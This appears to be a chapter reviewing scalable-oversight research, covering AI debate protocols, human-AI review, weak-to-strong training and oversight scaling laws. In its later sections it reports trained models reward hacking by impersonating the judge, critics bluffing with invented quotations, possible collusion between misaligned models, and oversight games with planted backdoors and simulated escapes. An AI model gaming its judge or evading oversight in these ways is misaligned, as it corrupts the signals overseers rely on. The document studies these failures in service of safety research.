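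Routing by confidence depends on a well-calibrated AI, meaning one that is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. If a model is often confident and wrong, its worst mistakes will bypass the judges, so people should check a random sample of the confident verdicts, just as they should for verdicts an AI grader doesn't flag. A team should also choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. Jain and colleagues didn't do this, although they did find a gain across a range of thresholds.

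The study covers only one task, in which people could look up the facts. The reference answers also came from people, so if the fact-checkers and the crowd workers made the same mistake, the scoring would count the people as right and the AI as wrong. As AI fact-checkers improve, it will become harder to find experts whose labels are reliable enough to score them.

### Do people and AI do better together?

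The review that Recchia and colleagues cite, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines different measures of performance using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did 0.23 worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

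Two tasks from one of these experiments show the same pattern. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This may be why routing helped at Google DeepMind, where it picked out the sentences that people judged better than the AI did. When people there judged every sentence with the AI's help, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

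Most of the 106 experiments predate current chatbots, but an update on generative AI found similar results. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which the earlier review had not found. The researchers treat these patterns as ideas for new experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. They warn that their agents may have misread some papers, because they checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

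### Reviewing default judgments

A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested whether AI could help with this work. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the random assignments included an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each of seven requirements, with an explanation and quotations from the case file. Software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file.

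Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88.4% of the time without the assistant and 93.7% with it, and they worked about a quarter faster when they used it. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time. Students using it did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant was small and not statistically significant.

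These averages are less impressive than they look, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements each group checked were unmet. A reviewer who marked every requirement as satisfied would have been right 93.8% of the time while missing every defect. The published rates imply that students found about 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it. Students with the assistant also wrongly rejected about 76 valid items, compared with 144 for those without it, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The eight extra defects may matter more than the drop in wrong rejections to a court worried about unjust judgments.

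Students rejected most of the assistant's mistakes but still sometimes relied on it too much. When the assistant was wrong, students who saw its advice tended to be right slightly less often than unaided students. Worledge and colleagues found few such cases for any one requirement, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the AIs were wrong at different rates. The court assistant made mistakes on about 7% of requirements, while Google DeepMind's fact-checker was wrong on nearly 40% of the sentences it was unsure about. On those sentences, showing people evidence with reasoning and a verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 2 points. If the AI had been right 93% of the time, the same gains and losses would have raised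 accuracy by about 12 points. A better overall result therefore doesn't require better human judgment.

That arithmetic doesn't explain why the students caught most of the mistakes. The court task was probably easier to check than a quotation from the web, because a student could open the cited page and see whether it gave the date of the last payment. A real quotation from the web may come from an unreliable page, or a better source that wasn't cited may disagree with it. The students had also practised on sample cases, and each question was narrow. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

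Citations can't be the whole explanation, since Google DeepMind's raters also saw quotations and still followed wrong verdicts. The court study had no group that saw verdicts without quotations, or quotations without verdicts, so it can't separate their effects. Adding those two groups would test each effect directly.

The students also differed from typical court staff. Of 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students were much more willing to reject a case, so AI help might make a bigger difference in the real court, where reviewers also have less time. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study there. The study should keep an unassisted group throughout, because Google DeepMind's results suggest that help that benefits new reviewers may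 not benefit experienced ones, and may even harm them.

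## Running a debate before a human judge

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs take opposite sides of a question and speak in turn before a person picks the winner. The law students who reviewed default judgments, by contrast, heard from only one AI. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The judge only has to decide who is right about the point on which the argument ends, not answer the whole question.

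In such a game, lying should be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent wherever the opponent probes it, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues left open whether people would be good enough judges.

### Finding one wrong number

Suppose a judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. One debater, Alice, gives a total that is 500 too high, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice must now give a subtotal for each half of the list. The two must add up to her total, so at least one subtotal is false. Bob adds up both halves and points to a false subtotal, and Alice then has to split that half in the same way. Each split halves the disputed part, so after ten splits Alice is making a claim about a single number. The judge looks it up and finds that she misstated it.

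The judge has done ten small additions instead of 1,023, checking that each pair of subtotals matched. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true subtotals every time, and Bob would have ended up disputing a number that matches the list. A list of about a million numbers takes only 20 halvings.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general result of this kind. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with $s$ elementary steps, the judge has to read at most

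$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the disputed step. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows where the error is.

### When neither debater can find the error

Real debaters have limited computing power, and an argument can contain an error that neither of them can locate. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument. Elizabeth Barnes pointed out the problem in 2020, after a project at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the project as a search for ways to get correct answers from experts without being an expert oneself.

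Suppose Alice argues in 1,000 steps of biochemistry that a drug is safe, and one step is wrong. Bob has good reason to doubt the conclusion, because similar drugs have caused harm, but he can't tell which step is wrong. Alice may not know either. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The judge will probably see a long argument whose one examined step holds up. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he insists there is an error somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too. Bob avoided this problem with the sum only because he could add up each half himself.

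### What the newer protocols assume and prove

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. It assumes that the debaters can write the task as an explicit procedure that occasionally needs a human judgement, and that an honest debater can carry it out with a manageable amount of computing. Under these assumptions, they prove that a dishonest debater gains nothing from vastly more computing power, and that a few human judgements are enough to catch a wrong claim. The honest debater can find an error by running the procedure. But many questions have no such procedure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of this work, explains that natural attempts to extend it by splitting questions into smaller ones run into obfuscated arguments again.

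The same three researchers developed this approach further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, so the estimator doesn't need to know exactly where the flaw is. The method assumes that the claim has a stable decomposition, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest one's.

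*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues including Brown-Cohen (2026), identifies two weaknesses in that guarantee. It holds on average over many questions, so it could fail on a particular one. It also ensures only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. The paper's new protocol removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems, making honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

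In the new protocol, Alice splits a claim into parts, and Bob either picks one to dispute or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose she claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of the 66 at random. If she had named only 50, a single false one would leave her short of a majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. He could instead object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

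Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers. If Alice's argument has $d$ layers of claims, each with sensitivity of at most $\rho$, Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one run of the debate is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and five layers, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing her in each run, so he needs about 3,100 runs to have a 95% chance of doing so. If a person judged the end of every run, that would take far fewer judgements than checking the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-layer argument with 99 parts in each split, but still a lot of human time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same problem if it can learn only verdicts from people. This doesn't contradict the 23 bits, because in that proof Bob already knows where to look.

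### Judges who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition. In the example with 1,024 numbers, a judge who misreads the last one declares the liar the winner. The paper studies a related procedure in which a person puts a series of checks to one AI and rejects its claim as soon as a check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the person wrongly marks one check in 20 as failed, a true claim passes ten checks only about 60% of the time.

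Mistakes that most judges share are more dangerous than random ones, because a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards claims that judges tend to get wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues called this "judge hacking" in 2026 and suggested that diverse juries might reduce it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

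In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 369 people who judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles, each designed to exploit a common bias, without changing the evidence in the story. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own.

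The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points come from styles selected because they worked. The test is fair in one respect, since a debater trained to win would also select those styles. But the other side's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent had no chance to point out the manipulation. Debate depends on that reply to deal with manipulation, as Michael (2024) said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. An experiment that allowed the reply would show how much of the effect remains.

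### Early experiments with a hidden text

In two experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired competitive debaters to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the judges couldn't see except for verified quotations the debaters chose to show them. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

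Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters in 2024. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate. Recchia and colleagues recount that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Michael cautions that the AI judge in those tests exaggerated this contrast by believing the consultant about 90% of the time.

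Judges in both experiments had not read the text that the debaters had, so debate could help just by showing them the right quotation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with weaker AI models as judges. On tasks with no hidden text, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. The early gains are therefore good evidence that debate can supply information a judge lacks, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for missing skill.

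### Judges who already hold a belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues studied judges who already held a belief, unlike those in the 2023 experiment, who started without strong opinions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

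Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct answers) to 57.6% (53 correct), a statistically significant gain. Accuracy did not rise with consultancy. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points either way, so the debate judges may have ended up no better than chance.

The arranged beliefs also left a lot of room for improvement. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The consultancy group finished 9 points lower than the debate group, but with about 80 people in consultancy and 92 in debate, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

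Judges' confidence after the debate helped predict their accuracy. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A team could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, although only 27.6% of verdicts would meet a threshold of 85.

### Juries of people and of AI models

Carro and colleagues also combined people's separate verdicts into small juries. Simple voting gave 62.5% accuracy after the debate, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%, the highest of the study's protocols with human judges. These figures fit 45 and 47 correct verdicts from 72 juries, a difference of only two. The researchers calculated both from verdicts they had already collected, and new juries would have to confirm the result. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve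 accuracy, as 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and many of the facts were probably already in these models' training data.

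Juries of seven AI models were not reliably better than juries of three, and requiring juries made up of copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy. When these copies discussed a debate without having to agree, a juror outvoted by the others was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In juries whose members differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, outvoted jurors were more likely to give up a wrong answer, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. Either difference could explain the improvement.

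Juries of AI graders outside debates have the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors drawn from a single model. At a correlation of 0.7, seven jurors give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single model.

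### A critic that can agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrank when judges could see the passage. They therefore tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

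They scored the judges with macro-F1. For the verdict "incorrect", let $TP$ be the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, $FP$ the number of right ones it rejects and $FN$ the number of wrong ones it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for the verdict "correct". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because the judge never catches an error. If the judge accepts 75 of the right solutions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, accuracy rises to 85% and macro-F1 to 0.74. Macro-F1 can therefore rise much more than accuracy does.

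Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
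| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique would therefore do nearly as well with less effort, at least when nobody is training the debaters.

In an online discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, one reader objected that macro-F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, and one who accepts 50% at random scores 0.50. This effect probably doesn't explain the paper's results. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected right ones hardly more often. A judge who merely guessed "incorrect" more often would have rejected more of both.

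The same reader complained that this was not really an adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer, and someone replied and accepted the point. The experiment is better evidence for independent critiques than for Irving's debate between opponents.

### Letting the AIs change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the contest between debaters. Two AI consultants start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and decides. On difficult academic questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate, in which neither consultant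 could switch answers.

Part of the gain comes from moving the decision away from the judge. If the judge accepts whatever the consultants agree on, its accuracy is roughly

$$P_{\text{both right}} + q \, P_{\text{still disagree}},$$

where $q$ is the chance that it picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Suppose the consultants end up both right on 50% of questions, both wrong on 20% and still divided on 30%. A judge with $q = 60\%$ scores 68%, and even a perfect judge of disputes would score only 80%, because it would accept every error the consultants shared. The method assumes that the consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. This makes it a promising way to use honest but fallible models, and a poor safeguard against one that is trying to deceive. Jiang and colleagues consider debate equally vulnerable to such a model, although debate at least gives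 the opponent a reason to expose it.

Most debate experiments so far have let the AIs argue more or less freely, but the proofs depend on strict rules for splitting a claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the free-form version in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. To test the theory itself, researchers would have to give human judges debates that follow a protocol such as Li's, on arguments long enough to hide an error.

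### Two checks before using a debate

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. It also tested only five pairings of AI models, so the result may not hold for human judges, but a team can easily test both conditions on its own judges.

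The health service could take 200 replies that doctors have already checked, including 40 that are wrong, and have the nurses and the critic assess them separately. If the nurses catch 24 of the errors and the critic catches 32 without raising more false alarms than they do, the critic can point out errors they miss. If both catch 24, the team should check whether they are the same 24, because a critic that finds different errors could still help.

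To learn whether the nurses check the critic's claims, the team can add some false critiques of sound replies and record whether the nurses open the patient's file before deciding. If they reject sound replies without checking the critic's claims, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help. The team could instead ask nurses to mark the line in the file that supports each criticism before they act on it, then repeat the test with new replies.

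## Training a model on supervision weaker than itself

Testing the critic and the nurses in this way shows a team how accurately they judge the model's current replies. If the team then trains the model on their verdicts, the model will adapt to these judges, who may then judge its replies less accurately.

In an extreme case, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on the school word problems in GSM8K, using a judge model's own verdicts on the answers as the reward. The judge did not see the reference answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The judge must therefore have passed at least 65% of the wrong answers at the start and at least 92% at the end.

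False approvals do more damage in training than false rejections. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns from debates.

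### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed studying this kind of supervision with a small model in the place of people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, and it becomes the weak supervisor. Its labels, mistakes included, then train a larger model, the student. The researchers also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

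$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 20 of a possible 30 percentage points, or two-thirds of the gap. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of the gap. A student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do.

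How much the student gains depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the supervisor is right 60% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the right answer is the more common label on every topic, and a student with enough examples can learn to answer correctly nearly every time. But if the supervisor is always right on six topics out of ten and always wrong on the other four, a student that learns the labels well will get the same four topics wrong.

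In the original experiments, students sometimes outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues also tried a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This can help the student resist a wrong label, but could also entrench its own mistakes. According to *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, Burns and colleagues found that methods of this kind often fail to give reward models a useful signal. That is a serious limitation, because RLHF depends on reward models.

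A common objection is that small models and people make different mistakes. People share misconceptions and tend to like answers that agree with them. A large model trained on human writing may predict these errors very well, so it could learn them along with the task. Experiments with small supervisors would then make human supervision look safer than it is. They could also make it look less safe than it is, since a small model and a large one trained on similar text may share mistakes that people don't make. Researchers could test which happens by training one student on labels from non-experts and another on labels from experts.

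Results from 2025 are mixed even when the supervisor is a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor labelled images that differed from those it had learned from. The student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, which makes the PGR negative. This matters because teams would want to use weak supervision on questions harder than the ones they have correct labels for. With the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. If gains generally shrink as the gap between supervisor and student widens, human supervision will help less as models pull further ahead of people.

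Consistency training uses no outside labels. It trains a model to give answers that help predict, and don't contradict, one another. AISI describes a 2025 experiment in which the method nearly matched training on labels. But a model can be consistently wrong, and for an open-ended research question, nobody knows in advance which answers to compare.

### Splitting a task among assistants

Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as weak as before. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, and Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. Both methods are meant to strengthen the supervisor with AI assistants, and then to improve the assistants in each round.

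In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the current model. Suppose a nurse is planning how a patient should change their medicines before an operation. The nurse asks one copy which of the medicines affect bleeding, another what the surgeon's notes require, and another whether the patient's kidney results change any dose. The nurse combines the replies into a plan, and the team trains the model to produce such plans directly. In the next round, each copy of the improved model can answer a question about as hard as the nurse's original one, so the nurse can use several copies to answer a harder question. Nurses can't do this for every training example, so the team may also train a model to imitate how they split questions and combine replies.

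In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge an answer rather than write it. The team first trains assistants on tasks that nurses can check, such as finding drug interactions or summarising a patient's record. A nurse reads the assistants' reports before rating a plan from the main model. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the main model trains against it as in ordinary RLHF. The trained main model can then help nurses judge a more capable system, such as one that schedules operations for a whole hospital.

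Both methods can accumulate errors. If a question splits into eight parts, each with a 97% chance of a correct reply, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is

$$0.97^8 \approx 0.78.$$

If each part splits into eight more, and each of those into another eight, there are 512 small questions. Even with 99% accuracy on each, the chance that all of them are right is only about 0.6%. The final answer can still be right if little depends on the wrong parts. Checking also helps. If nurses caught and corrected four out of five errors in the eight-part example, the chance that all eight parts are right would rise to 95%. Asking several copies of one model the same question helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The assistants for the next round then learn any uncaught mistakes during training.

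Some tasks are also hard to split because the answer depends on how the parts fit together. A patient might mention tiredness, swollen ankles and needing an extra pillow at night. Each symptom could have a harmless explanation, but together they suggest heart failure, and three assistants that each see one symptom may all report nothing urgent. The nurse could give every assistant the full record, but then each would have to deal with the whole problem. Similarly, checking two parts of a program separately won't reveal a fault that appears only when they interact.

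### Training through debate

Debate can also supply a training signal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts, and AI judges then answered questions about the texts more accurately. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not produce a similar gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better ones.

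Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged throughout training.

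In the ordinary version, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which commented on the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic were each rewarded according to their share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one further run in which they rewarded correct answers directly.

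| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but this is only about 2 points. The PGR also depends on the starting point. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. Measured from that baseline, as Burns and colleagues would measure it, AI feedback alone recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

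The results after the peak matter more, because a team without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks and could easily train for too long. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was added.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver didn't learn this trick when it faced a critic, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

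Slower training may account for some of the delay in reward hacking, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the same learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

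The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. But a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Changes that seemed to make the judge's task easier did not work as well as adding a critic. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and later fell sharply. Reward hacking began sooner when the judge chose between two solutions.

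Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy close to that of the normal judge with one critique. The extra reply did not help the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing. These results suggest that rebuttals may be worth including only when the judge is very weak.

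Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model, Qwen3-30B. Kenton and colleagues say that the solver became more accurate at mathematics while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the attacks left the judge accepting both at the same rate, the reward would no longer favor correct solutions.

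Researchers haven't settled whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two roles must train together. They also cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by picking the best of several attempts. In that study, a critic helped, but optimising it added little.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. After training, they plan to use only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. This is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the answers improved, but a nurse reading a live debate would still need protection from an invented quotation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the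 judge.

### How success changes as the gap grows

Experiments with one judge and one model don't show what happens as models pull further ahead of their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with four games in which one language model is the overseer and its opponent tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. If the overseer's rating is $G$ and the opponent's is $H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

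$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they measured by its Chatbot Arena score. The results below are for an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
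| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

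These estimates already assume the best number of chained overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let $g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and $a$ the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is then

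$$\left[1 + 10^{(g/n - a)/400}\right]^{-n}.$$

With $g = 1{,}000$ and $a = 600$, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of six about 62%. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, so a seventh step would slightly lower the chain's success rate. Chaining doesn't help when the overseer has no advantage. One step then succeeds 0.3% of the time, and two succeed slightly less often.

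The estimates for a 400-point gap rely on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues tested single steps, not chains, and the formula treats the steps as independent. But a model with an undetected fault could become the overseer for the next step and miss the same fault there.

The games also simplify real supervision. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The planted faults only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. More able models produced working faults more often, but these were no harder to detect. Most importantly for training, nobody updated the opponents on the overseers' verdicts, so the games leave out the adaptation that Zhou and Kenton's team observed. The percentages are therefore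 poor forecasts. The slopes are more useful because they help identify tasks where overseers gain more from extra ability than their opponents do.

### What to monitor during training

The most important check is to have experts label fresh samples throughout training, because labels on earlier outputs can't show which mistakes the model has learned since.

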